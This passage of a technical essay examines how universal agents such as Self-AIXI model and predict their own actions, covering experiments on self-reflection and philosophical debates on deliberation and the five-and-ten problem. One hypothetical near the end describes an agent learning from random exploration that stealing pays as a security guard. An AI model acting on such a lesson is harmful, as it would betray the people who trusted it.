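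Planning one step further would solve the simple version, because the agent would then choose its action in the water instead of predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues define agents that plan any fixed number of steps, *k*, and use the self-model to predict their actions after that. They argue that once the self-model has learned to predict *k*-step plans, planning *k* steps on top of it amounts to planning 2*k* steps, and so on. They prove that such agents approach full planning, again under extra assumptions. In the ten-stroke crossing, a two-step planner still has to rely on its self-model for nine strokes.

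Wyeth sees a trade-off, because an agent that plans all its later actions assumes it will carry them out. If a cramp or a fault could override its plan in the water, the doubt expressed by *p* is useful information that the planner cannot use.

### One mixture for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI keeps separate beliefs about itself and about the world. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines both in a single universal mixture over complete histories, which are generated by machines with a reflective oracle. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, given the history and that action. Its hypothesis class includes its own policy, unlike joint AIXI's, so the usual theorem guarantees that it learns to predict both its percepts and its actions.

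Wyeth shows that the probabilities the joint mixture and the product of the two separate mixtures assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. A machine with the oracle can compute the product, so the joint mixture includes it as a hypothesis. In the other direction, the joint mixture's predictions of percepts form an environment, which the mixture over environments includes, and its predictions of actions form a policy, which the mixture over policies includes. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. But the constant may be huge, so the two agents' early choices can be very different.

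Wyeth also tried to replace the off-policy condition with something easier to interpret, namely that the agent trusts itself. Let $\psi$ be the true environment, which has to be deterministic, and let $\psi^{\pi_S}$ be the distribution over histories when the agent acts in it. The proposed theorem is that for any ε there is a δ such that, if

$$\xi\ge(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}$$

the agent's policy is within ε of optimal. An agent that is nearly sure what world it is in, and nearly sure that it will go on choosing the best next action, would then need no long-range planning.

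A note added to the post marks this theorem as broken. The proof replaces the value of the agent's later behaviour with the maximum over its next actions, then over the actions after those, and so on. This requires correct values for actions the agent would never take, but the agent may underestimate those values.

In Sink or swim, suppose the agent gives probability 0.99 to the true hypothesis, under which its policy is to stay, and 0.01 to one under which it jumps and sinks. To evaluate jumping, it conditions on having jumped. This rules out the first hypothesis, leaving only the second, so jumping seems to be worth 0. The agent therefore stays, as the first hypothesis predicted. Raising 0.99 to 0.999999 makes no difference. A universal mixture would also contain hypotheses in which the agent jumps and swims, but they help only if they outweigh the ones in which it sinks. Wyeth doubts that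 the theorem is true as stated and suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might make it hold.

### Playing against someone similar

Meulemans and colleagues arrived at a similar agent in November 2025 while studying how agents learn in groups. Agents in their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, form beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and update those beliefs on actions as well as percepts.

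If every universe is deterministic, each one already fixes everything the agent will do. To evaluate an action, the agent sets aside all the universes in which it does something else. It then picks the action whose remaining universes give it the most reward, as though its choice determined which universe it lives in.

This changes what the agent does when it meets another agent like itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Now suppose the agent assigns probability *s* to universes in which the other player is an exact copy that will act as it does, and 1 − *s* to universes in which the other player is unrelated. Cooperating gets the agent 1 more than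 defecting if the other player is a copy, and 1 less if not. The agent therefore cooperates if *s* is above one half, provided that considering either action doesn't change *s*.

Self-AIXI would defect at any value of *s*. When it considers cooperating, it revises its beliefs about its own policy but not about the other player, who is part of the environment.

The agent has some reason to expect players similar to itself, because its prior favors simple universes. If its program is 1,000 bits long, describing a universe that runs the program twice may take only a few dozen bits more than describing one that runs it once, while adding a particular unrelated 1,000-bit player takes about 1,000 bits more. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This may be far too little information to make cooperation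 worthwhile, since opponents with very short programs are also likely.

Two new kinds of equilibrium describe where such players end up. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, those beliefs match the real similarities between players. Players with a grain of truth always come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and they reach an embedded equilibrium under further conditions. The two can differ because players may never test a false belief. For example, two players may cooperate forever because each believes that the other would match a defection, and neither defects to find out.

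All this requires the players' hypotheses to include the universe they are in. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can meet this requirement. They also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor. They prove that one exists, so agents that rely on it can predict one another without an endless regress.

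### Should an agent learn from its own actions?

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues for the opposite rule. His hypotheses are also programs that generate complete histories, but an agent's own actions never count as evidence for or against them. After action *a* and observation *o*, the weight of program *p* becomes

$$w(p\mid h,a,o)=\frac{w(p\mid h)\,\nu_p(o\mid h,a)}{\sum_q w(q\mid h)\,\nu_q(o\mid h,a)}$$

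The probability that *p* gave to the action itself does not appear.

His argument uses two programs that make the same predictions about how the world responds but different predictions about what the agent will do. Suppose one gives left a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.1, and the agent acts by sampling from its own forecasts. If it treats its own actions as evidence and happens to press left twice, the programs' weights move from 0.5 each to 0.988 and 0.012. The agent is now nearly certain of the first program, although it has learned nothing about the world. The problem is worse if the programs also predict different rewards. For this reason, Joint AIXI prefers one of two equally good buttons, whereas under Ortega's rule it would value them equally.

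Ortega's agent continues whatever pattern it finds in its experience instead of maximising reward. At certain points, it is chosen at random whether the world shows the next piece of the pattern or the agent has to supply it, and the agent can't tell which in advance. If the pattern is deterministic and the true program has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, an agent that supplies half the pieces makes at most about 69 mistakes on average over its whole life. If it supplies nine pieces in ten, the bound is about 624. The agent doesn't need to plan because the world has already shown it what to do, but that behaviour isn't guaranteed to earn much reward.

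The agents differ in what they learn from their actions:

| Agent | Past actions are evidence about itself | Past actions are evidence about the world |
|---|---|---|
| Self-AIXI | Yes | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Ortega's agent | No | No |

Ortega's rule is safer for an agent whose hypotheses don't include its own policy. Joint AIXI's predictor, which counts actions as evidence, can fail to learn that a box copies its button. Wyeth and Hutter fixed this by normalising the predictor's probabilities, but the resulting guarantee is weak. A mixture that updates only on percepts avoids the failure. With a reflective oracle, the danger decreases over time, because actions the agent can predict give it no new evidence.

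Ortega's rule can lead to worse results when agents resemble each other. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to a universe in which it and its copy both cooperate and one in which both defect. If considering an action doesn't change those weights, the agent expects a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so both copies defect and get 1 each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. But if the agent's beliefs instead consist of a single program that flips a coin and gives the result to both players, the correlation between their actions lies inside one hypothesis and the rule preserves it. The agent then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both sets of beliefs give the same probability to every possible history, so Meulemans and colleagues' agent would treat them alike, while under Ortega's rule the choice depends on how the beliefs are divided into programs.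 No such division can be read from a trained neural network that only outputs probabilities, which is one reason Meulemans and colleagues give for preferring ordinary conditioning.

Self-AIXI couldn't adopt the rule completely either. Its candidate policies predict only actions, so if actions never counted as evidence, the policies' weights would never change and the agent would learn nothing about itself. It could, however, count its past actions and leave out the one it is considering, as in the equation that Wyeth and colleagues corrected. The agent that is 99 per cent sure it follows its own policy would then jump. Imagining a jump wouldn't rule out that hypothesis, and because the policy swims once it is in the water, jumping is worth at least 0.99. But the same equation would keep the agent that is unsure whether it is bold or timid from jumping, because it leaves out the evidence that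 would have persuaded that agent to jump.

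## What do experiments show about agents with and without a self-model?

Nobody can run Self-AIXI, so experiments can't test its theorems directly. Researchers have instead given small learning programs limited knowledge of themselves, or put them in situations where such knowledge should help. These experiments provide evidence about whether self-knowledge earns an agent more reward, but not about whether that knowledge can be complete.

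### Environments that simulate the agent

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2022), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, define an extended environment, whose percept *e* can depend on the agent's policy π as well as on the history *h* and the action *a*:

$$\text{ordinary: } e=\mu(h,a)\qquad\qquad \text{extended: } e=\mu(\pi,h,a)$$

An extended environment can run a copy of the agent on a history that never happened and base the real agent's reward on what the copy does. Rewinding an ordinary environment to try a second path would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first path.

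In an environment called Tempting Button, the agent finds a button on a quarter of its turns. Pushing it earns 1 and leaving it alone costs 1. On the other turns there is no button, and the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates what the agent would have done with a button there, and gives −1 if the copy pushes it and +1 if it doesn't. An agent that pushes with probability *p* therefore averages

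$$0.25(2p-1)+0.75(1-2p)=0.5-p$$

per turn. Always pushing averages −0.5 and never pushing averages +0.5, although whenever a button is present, pushing it brings a reward and has no later cost.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment for 100,000 steps. Q-learning, which updates an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, averaged −0.449. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, averaged −0.467. A2C averaged −0.498 and PPO averaged −0.242; both adjust a policy network directly. Tossing a coin at every button would have averaged 0. The algorithms learn from the actions they take, and in a room without a button those actions are irrelevant.

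None of the algorithms in the experiment has a self-model. The results show that ordinary learning can fail when rewards depend on hypothetical behaviour, but not that a self-model would have solved the problem.

Another environment, Ignore Rewards, simulates the agent on the same history with every past reward set to zero. The real agent receives a reward of 1 if its action matches the simulated agent's and -1 otherwise. This is nearly paradoxical, since an agent that works out the rule will ignore rewards because it is rewarded for doing so.

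### A measure of self-reflection

Alexander and colleagues propose to measure how self-reflective an agent is by its performance across all extended environments, with more weight on simple ones, as in AIXI's prior:

$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. The sum covers the computable extended environments in which every computable agent's total reward lies between −1 and 1. The formula adapts Shane Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence, which covers only ordinary environments.

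The two measures can disagree about agents that differ only in situations they never reach. Suppose one agent always presses left, and another presses left unless it has already pressed right, in which case it presses right again. Both always press left in ordinary environments, but an extended environment can simulate an impossible history in which the agent has pressed right, then reward only the agent that would still press left. Self-AIXI's beliefs about what it would do in the water are also about a situation it never reaches.

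Nobody can compute this measure exactly, and its value depends on the choice of universal machine. In a preprint, Alexander and colleagues used a rough substitute, a set of 25 equally weighted extended environments. They added a reversed copy of each one, with rewards and punishments swapped, so that an agent that ignores its environment scores zero.

They also tested a modification called the Reality Check. A modified agent looks through its history and checks that each recorded action is one it would have taken. If so, it acts as usual. If not, it repeats its first action forever. The scores are averages over five runs:

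| Agent | Original | With Reality Check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The modification improved all four learning algorithms, but Simple scored highest. Simple takes the first available action that hasn't yet been punished in the current situation. In Ignore Rewards, it starts with the first action, matches the copy, earns 1 and never changes. In the reversed version, it loses 1 on its first turn and switches to the second action. The copy has seen no punishment and sticks with the first action, so they differ and Simple earns 1 on every later turn. Simple therefore does almost perfectly in both versions without any self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues attribute its high score to the library's lack of sophistication.

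The published paper adds harder tests that combine extended environments with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In one combination, the agent has two joysticks that move the cart identically. It is penalized whenever it uses a different joystick from the one it would have used if all its past rewards had been zero. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the Reality Check clearly improved both DQN and PPO. It also helped in a combination that rewards an agent for acting as if it learned at half its actual speed.

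The modified agents probably don't know more about themselves. In real play the recorded actions are always the agent's own, so the Reality Check always passes and the agent learns nothing from it. The modification makes some environments easier by changing how the simulated copy behaves, which makes the agent simpler to simulate. In Ignore Rewards, the copy of a Q-learner eventually finds an action in its history that it wouldn't have taken, and from then on it repeats one fixed action. The environment then rewards one fixed action, which any learner can discover. In Tempting Button, the Reality Check should make no difference, because that environment alters only the latest observation, not the recorded actions.

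### What self-prediction leaves out

In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) argues that an agent could predict itself and still lack three abilities: distinguishing what it caused from what it only observed, reporting its state so that a listener understands, and making commitments that others can trust. Bennett directs this argument partly at Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, whose agents predict themselves along with the rest of their universe.

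Suppose a lamp on the two-button box lights up when the agent presses left, and also when somebody else does. If the agent could earn more reward by responding differently in these two cases, its memory has to record which one occurred for it to do so. Bennett proves this as a theorem, though it follows almost directly from the assumption. AIXI and its relatives meet this requirement for their official actions because their histories list those actions separately from percepts. An effect that the agent produces in some other way reaches it as a percept, with no label showing that the agent caused it.

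Bennett's simulation for this requirement compares ways of choosing between rules that fit the same data, not agents with and without the label. Suppose the agent has only ever pressed left while a red light was on. "The red light is on" may then fit its experience as well as "I pressed left and the power is on", although only the longer rule will still hold if the bulb is changed. In each random world, one selector took the shortest rule that fitted, and another took what Bennett calls the weakest rule, the one compatible with the most further conditions.

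The selectors disagreed on 31 per cent of tasks. When all unseen conditions were equally likely, the weakest rule was always the best choice, while the shortest fell short by 13 bits on average, or odds about 8,000 times worse. The weakest rule's perfect score follows from the setup, since the rule compatible with the most possibilities must be the best bet when all are equally likely. When some conditions were more likely than others, the weakest rule fell short by 0.2 bits on average and the shortest by 7.3. The result is a reason to be wary of trusting the shortest explanation, but it applies only loosely to AIXI, which averages over every program that fits its history.

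The simulation of reporting has a speaker who must get a symbol across to a listener. The listener decodes messages by a scrambled alphabet, drawn from a known set of possibilities, and the speaker trained with a different one. Before the real message, the speaker may send test signals and see how the listener decodes them. With two test signals, the success rates were:

| Speaker | Listener's code stays fixed | Code changes between episodes |
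|---|---|---|
| Assumes the code it trained with | 18.5% | 28.2% |
| Sends random test signals | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Chooses the most informative test signals | 92.6% | 92.8% |
| Already knows the code | 96.1% | 95.9% |

A simpler case shows why testing helps. If a listener is equally likely to take a one-bit message literally or to reverse it, a speaker who doesn't know which will succeed half the time. After one test signal, the speaker knows which kind of listener it is and can succeed every time.

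This supports Bennett's claim that knowing one's own state isn't enough to report it. The speaker always knows its symbol perfectly, but it lacks a model of the listener, which Bennett counts as part of a "second-order self". However, the speakers that run tests also get two observations that the other speaker doesn't, so it is fairer to compare random tests with well-chosen ones. The gain there is about eight percentage points.

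To study commitment, Bennett calculated the equilibria of a trust game in which one player decides whether to trust a system, which can then cooperate or exploit that trust. If the system gets 3 points per round for exploiting, 2 for cooperating and 1 when it isn't trusted, the other player foresees the exploitation and refuses to trust it. A free promise to cooperate doesn't change this. If the system can instead give up 2.5 points once to remove its option to exploit, it gains 1 point per round from being trusted, so it comes out ahead in games of three rounds or more.

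Across Bennett's randomly generated payoffs, the trust rate was zero both when the system stayed silent and when it made non-binding promises. With binding, the rate was 44 per cent at a horizon of one round and 95 per cent at five. In a variant where some systems are honest by nature and others may lie, non-binding promises produced a trust rate of 63 per cent, because they gave some evidence about which type the system was. Binding still produced more trust than promises alone when the horizon was two rounds or longer.

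Perfect self-prediction would not help the unbound system, because it would correctly predict that it would break its promise. It needs control over its later choices. Bennett holds that binding oneself requires a "third-order self", an even more deeply nested model of oneself and one's audience. The simulation can't test this because the binding move is built in. A time lock on a safe, which has no self-model, would have the same effect on the other player.

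### An agent that infers its own pain

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, compared learning agents with and without a belief about an internal state that they call pain. Each agent used Q-learning to look for food on a seven-by-seven grid. It received a reward of 1 for every step spent on the food and nothing elsewhere. The food either stayed in one place for the agent's whole life of 2,500 steps or moved to another corner every 1,250 steps in a life of 5,000.

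The agents learned from a reward of their own, which extends a formula by Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*:

$$w_1r+w_2\,(r-Q)+w_3\,(r-\rho)-w_4\,b$$

Here *r* is the reward for food, *Q* is what the agent expected from its action, and *ρ* is a fixed aspiration level. The last term, *b*, is the probability the agent assigns to being in pain. If the sum of the other terms is negative, the agent records a "noxious" observation; otherwise it records a "harmless" one. It then updates *b* by Bayes' rule.

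In the "normal" version, a noxious observation has a probability of 0.8 when the agent is in pain and 0.1 when it is not. One noxious observation raises *b* from 0.22 to about 0.70, and a harmless one right after it lowers *b* to about 0.08. In the "chronic" version, a noxious observation has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain. Petrowski and Gašić adapted both versions from *A Bayesian model for chronic pain* (Eckert, Pabst and Endres, 2022), in which the simulated chronic patient hardly responds to harmless sensations.

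Petrowski and Gašić searched 312,130 reward functions for each environment and reported the best agent of each type, averaged over 300 runs. With moving food, the agents spent this many of their 5,000 steps on it:

| Other terms in the reward | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Food and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Aspiration only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
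| All three | 4,195 | 4,210 | 4,236 |

Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent performs better when it models one of its own internal states. But the chronic agents, which did best in every row, learn nothing about themselves. Their observations are equally likely with or without pain, so *b* stays at about 0.78 whatever happens. The pain term therefore subtracts a constant from every reward, as Petrowski and Gašić partly acknowledge when they compare it to a fixed aspiration level. For the best chronic agent in the top row, the reward is almost zero for each step on the food and about −0.7 for every other step.

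The normal agent in the top row has the same problem. Its reward before the pain term is never negative, so it never records a noxious observation, and *b* settles at about 0.05. Subtracting even this small constant nearly doubled its time on the food.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) gives an explanation that doesn't involve introspection. Lowering every reward by a constant is equivalent to starting the agent with optimistic value estimates for everything it hasn't tried. If untried actions start at a value of zero and each step gives a negative reward, the estimated values of tried actions soon fall below zero, so the agent explores untried ones.

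When aspiration is the only other term, *b* does vary, rising when the agent is away from the food and falling when it is on it. In that case, the normal pain term added two steps in 5,000, which was not a significant gain. The strongest evidence that an informative belief helps comes from the stationary food. With all three other terms in the reward, the normal agent spent 2,311 steps on the food, compared with 2,301 for the chronic agent and 2,291 for the agent without pain. Any benefit from tracking the state, beyond that of subtracting a constant, was therefore around half a per cent.

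### Removing or ignoring a self-model

A cleaner test is to disable the self-model in a trained system, as *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) did in 20 repetitions. Task accuracy hardly changed, falling from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent. But the system's confidence became constant, so it no longer distinguished correct answers from mistakes. This is partly a result of the design, because the component that reports confidence gets its information from the self-model. Still, a system can evidently do a task about as well when its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are likely to be wrong.

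*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) tested whether a self-model improves choices. A network learned to predict the effects of interventions on itself. In new cases, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the true effects, compared with 0.11 for a control trained on the same results in scrambled order. The network then chose better actions when it used this self-model than when it was made to ignore the model and act at random.

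The self-model's advantage almost disappeared against a competitor that only stored the effect of each single intervention and added these effects together. The self-model's chosen action fell short of the best one available by 0.261, compared with 0.286 for the competitor, but the competitor picked the best action more often.

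## What happens to choice when an agent is certain what it will do?

The small agent with the noisy two-button box can work out that it will press right next, because it has its own code and its value of *p*. This does no harm, since its rule only compares *p* with one half. But many agents choose by comparing what would follow from each action. If such an agent already knows it will press right, it must still work out what would happen if it pressed left, which it is certain not to do.

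Philosophers discuss this problem under Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction," which means that people who are still deciding what to do can't also predict what they will do. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions. In the weak version, an agent facing a choice gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, which Levi and Wolfgang Spohn defended, the agent gives its options no probabilities at all.

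If the strong thesis is right, no agent can have complete introspective access while it is choosing, even if it isn't inclined to defy its forecasts. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a weaker claim, that full information about a free agent won't always be enough to predict its action. The diagonal argument already establishes something similar for agents like *D*.

### Betting on one's own actions

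Spohn and Levi measure probabilities by bets. If an agent is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200, its probability of winning is 90/200 = 0.45. This method fails when the agent bets on its own action. Suppose the agent prefers B to A by 4 units. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 gains the agent 5, so it is worth taking the bet and doing A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but gains only 2, so the agent refuses it. Its willingness to bet depends on the gain rather than the odds, so it doesn't reveal a probability.

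Levi's own argument goes further. Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b*, and someone offers it a bet that pays 1 if it does *a*. At any price up to 1, taking the bet and doing *a* is at least as good as refusing the bet, doing *b*, or both. The fair price is therefore the whole stake, so the agent's probability of doing *a* is 1. By the weak thesis, *b* is then no longer an option. The same would happen in every choice, so the advice to choose the best option would never rule anything out. To avoid this result, Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, denies that agents should have betting probabilities for their options. He allows that they might have other kinds of probabilities, but thinks these would be useless in deliberation.

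Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to both bet on A and do A, but unwilling to take the bet by itself, since it may doubt that it would then do A. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Levi replies that the agent controls the whole combination, so it has no room for such doubt. He seems right about the case he describes, but his reply shows only that bets are a poor way to measure an agent's probabilities for its own actions. As Rabinowicz points out, offering a bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure.

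He also describes an arrangement that avoids this problem, in which the agent agrees to a price before it learns whether it must buy or sell the bet. Suppose the stake is 1 and the agent's probability of doing A is 0.7. At a price of 0.6 it would lose 0.1 on average by selling, and at 0.8 it would lose 0.1 on average by buying. If it guards against the worse case, it accepts only a price of 0.7. The agreement gives it no new reason to do or avoid A, because it doesn't know which side of the bet it will be on.

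### Are these probabilities any use?

Spohn argues more simply that an agent chooses the option it likes best, however probable that option is, so the probability has no role. Rabinowicz answers that an agent could save time by thinking less about unattractive options it is unlikely to choose. Such probabilities also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow in the city where Death has predicted he will be. As he leans towards fleeing to Aleppo, it seems more likely that Death will be there, so staying looks better. As he then leans towards staying, Aleppo looks better again.

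James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, gives a larger role to the probabilities an agent assigns to its own actions, as *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) explains. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do A, so I should do A" is a fallacy, but he thinks an agent decides by becoming more confident that it will do what looks best. This belief helps make itself true, so it isn't wishful thinking. While deliberating, the agent is therefore free to ignore its earlier evidence about what it was likely to do.

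*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) rejects the thesis that agents have no probabilities for the acts they are deliberating about, because it would leave gaps throughout Bayesian theory. Suppose that in the afternoon you give a probability of one half to ordering red wine at dinner. According to the thesis, this probability vanishes when you start to deliberate and another appears when you finish, although Bayesian agents are supposed to change their probabilities only in response to evidence. The gaps also extend to events that depend on the choice. If Hájek's wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then while he is deciding where to go he can't have a probability for her worrying either.

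In a second paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. Similarly, a detective who was 75 per cent sure that the butler did it has no current probability while still thinking through new evidence. They think the deeper reason for the gap is that you answer the question "Do I believe it is raining?" by considering the weather, not your mind. In the same way, someone who is deciding answers "What will I do?" by considering what is worth doing. Much of the remaining dispute is about words. If your phone predicts your breakfast order while you are making up your mind, a probability exists, but whether it is yours depends on what counts as part of you.

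Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* takes a middle position. Someone who has kept 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions is thinking of running a marathon. Another runner is fully prepared to train but has a 30 per cent chance of getting a place by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But if the first runner treats her 30 per cent as lottery odds, she makes a mistake about what is up to her, because she can decide to keep training, unlike winning a lottery. She can still use the figure, for example as a reason to arrange some support.

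The strong thesis holds only for some designs of universal agent. Wyeth notes that it holds for AIXI, which plans its actions and never predicts them. It doesn't hold for Self-AIXI, which assigns a probability to each of its actions at the moment of choice without contradiction. The weak thesis is harder to dismiss, because an agent's calculations can fail when it is certain what it will do.

### Dividing by zero

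An agent that follows evidential decision theory values an action by what it expects to happen given that it takes the action. The usual formula for the probability of an outcome *B* given an action *A* is

$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't do *A*, the fraction's numerator and denominator are both zero, so the formula gives no answer. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, standard Bayesian theory makes this unavoidable for an agent that knows its own deterministic code. The theory assumes logical omniscience, so an agent that knows both its code and its inputs also knows its next action.

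One response is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by the formula. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*. This allows probabilities conditional on an action the agent is certain it won't take, but doesn't determine what they should be. Suppose an agent is certain that it will press right, and expects a reward of 0.3 for doing so. The probability axioms allow it to expect a reward of 0.1 for pressing left. It then presses right, as it expected, and never discovers that pressing left yields a reward of 1.

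Causal decision theory avoids the division. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the value of an action as

$$U(A)=\sum_K P(K)\,u(A,K)$$

where each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. If the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that pressing left would pay 1, and otherwise expects nothing from it, left is worth 0.8 even if the agent is sure it will press right. But the agent needs a source for these hypotheses. AIXI has one by definition, because each of its environments takes actions as inputs. An embedded agent sees only a single history in which it took one action at each step. Demski and Garrabrant stress that such an agent can't observe how the world would have responded to other actions.

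### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how an agent that reasons by proof can fail at a very easy choice. The agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The universe is a program that pays whatever the agent takes. The agent has the code of both programs, and it searches for a proof of a sentence of the following form, where *x* and *y* are each 0, 5 or 10:

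> If I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*.

If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5. If the search ends without one, it takes 10.

The agent's rule tells it to take 5 if it can prove the sentence *S*, "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0". It seems that the agent should find no such proof and take 10. In formal logic, though, "if I take 10, I get 0" is false only if the agent takes 10 and gets something other than 0, so it is true if the agent takes 5. In this universe, *S* is therefore true exactly when the agent takes 5, and the rule tells the agent to take 5 if it can prove a sentence equivalent to "I take 5".

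1. Suppose *S* is provable. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so it takes 5.
2. It then gets 5, which makes the first half of *S* true. Since it doesn't take 10, the second half is true as well.
3. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent's axioms can prove this from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, it follows that *S* is provable.
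5. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The logic is correct, and the agent doesn't believe anything false, since *S* is true of an agent that takes the 5. More thinking therefore won't correct the choice. People can also have odd beliefs about actions they won't take. If you are sure you will take the 10 dollars, you may think you would have to be blind to take the 5. That belief is harmless because it concerns the worse option.

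The agent described above takes 10 only by default, so the design may seem contrived. Another version searches for a proof of what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the action that the proof shows is better. In this simple universe it takes 10, because the genuine proof is short. But a programmer could replace the universe with an equivalent program that is much harder to analyse. This would make the genuine proof much longer but barely lengthen the spurious one, so the agent would find the spurious proof first.

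### Keeping the agent uncertain

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why making an agent uncertain about its own hardware often fails to solve this problem. First, if an agent is 95 per cent sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through in the case where it is. Second, even if the agent gives every action a positive probability, it may be wrong about what an action would lead to. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose left is worth 5, and right is worth 10 to a healthy agent and nothing to a damaged one. Even if damage accounts for only 99 per cent of the agent's small probability of going right, it values right at 0.1 and keeps going left, whether that probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

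Forced exploration makes the agent try each action now and then. If our agent faces the five-and-ten problem 1,000 times and is forced to take the 10-dollar bill in 1 per cent of rounds, it does so about ten times and receives 10 dollars each time. An agent that learns from these results will switch to the 10-dollar bill. If it is then forced to take the 5-dollar bill in 1 per cent of rounds, exploration costs it an average of 5 cents a round.

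The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could conclude that taking the larger bill yields 10 dollars when it explores and nothing in other rounds. Exploration can also be dangerous. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of trying a fatal action at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 steps.

The results of exploration can mislead too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or treats it as a one-off. The agent could then learn that stealing is worthwhile, although an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

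A stricter remedy is for the agent to search, before it compares the bills, for a proof that it won't take 5 and for a proof that it won't take 10. If it finds either, it immediately takes the bill it proved it wouldn't take. This blocks the spurious proof. The universe pays 10 to an agent that takes 10, so *S* implies that the agent doesn't take 10. If *S* had a short proof, a slightly longer one would show that the agent doesn't take 10. The agent would find it and take 10, which would make *S* false. So if the axioms prove only truths, and the search for proofs about its own action goes a little further than the search for payoffs, the agent never finds a proof of *S*, and it takes 10.

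This agent resembles *D*, except that it defies a prediction only when it finds a proof of it. An outsider who trusts the axioms can easily show that the agent will take 10. The same result can be proved from the agent's own axioms by tracing the whole program step by step, but that proof is too long for the agent's search to find. The remedy therefore works by keeping the agent from knowing its action in advance.

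Demski and Garrabrant suggest a similar rule for agents that use probabilities, in which an agent too sure of its action takes a different one. Suppose an agent presses right whenever the probability it assigns to doing so is below 1 per cent, and otherwise presses left. "I will press right" then behaves like the sentence "my price today is below *p*", so a logical inductor's probability for it should settle near 1 per cent. The agent can know how often it will explore by pressing right, but it can't know when it will do so.

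### If the agent reads its own source code

Wyeth raises the problem for self-reflective AIXI, which learns about itself and its world from a single mixture over complete histories. Wyeth presumes that if this agent read its own source code, it would become certain of its future decisions and would then have to consider impossible alternatives. It can't divide by zero, because its mixture gives every finite history positive probability, but learning can push the probability of an action very close to zero. Wyeth describes what happens then as an open problem that nobody has yet stated precisely.

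The cosmic-ray example suggests what could go wrong when an agent reads its own source code. The code reaches the agent as a percept, a long string of bits. In some hypotheses the string describes the agent correctly, and in others it is out of date, forged or irrelevant. Reading it can make the agent nearly certain that it is correct. But when the agent considers an action that the code would never choose, as in the Sink or swim example, the only hypotheses left are those in which the text is wrong or the machine is faulty.

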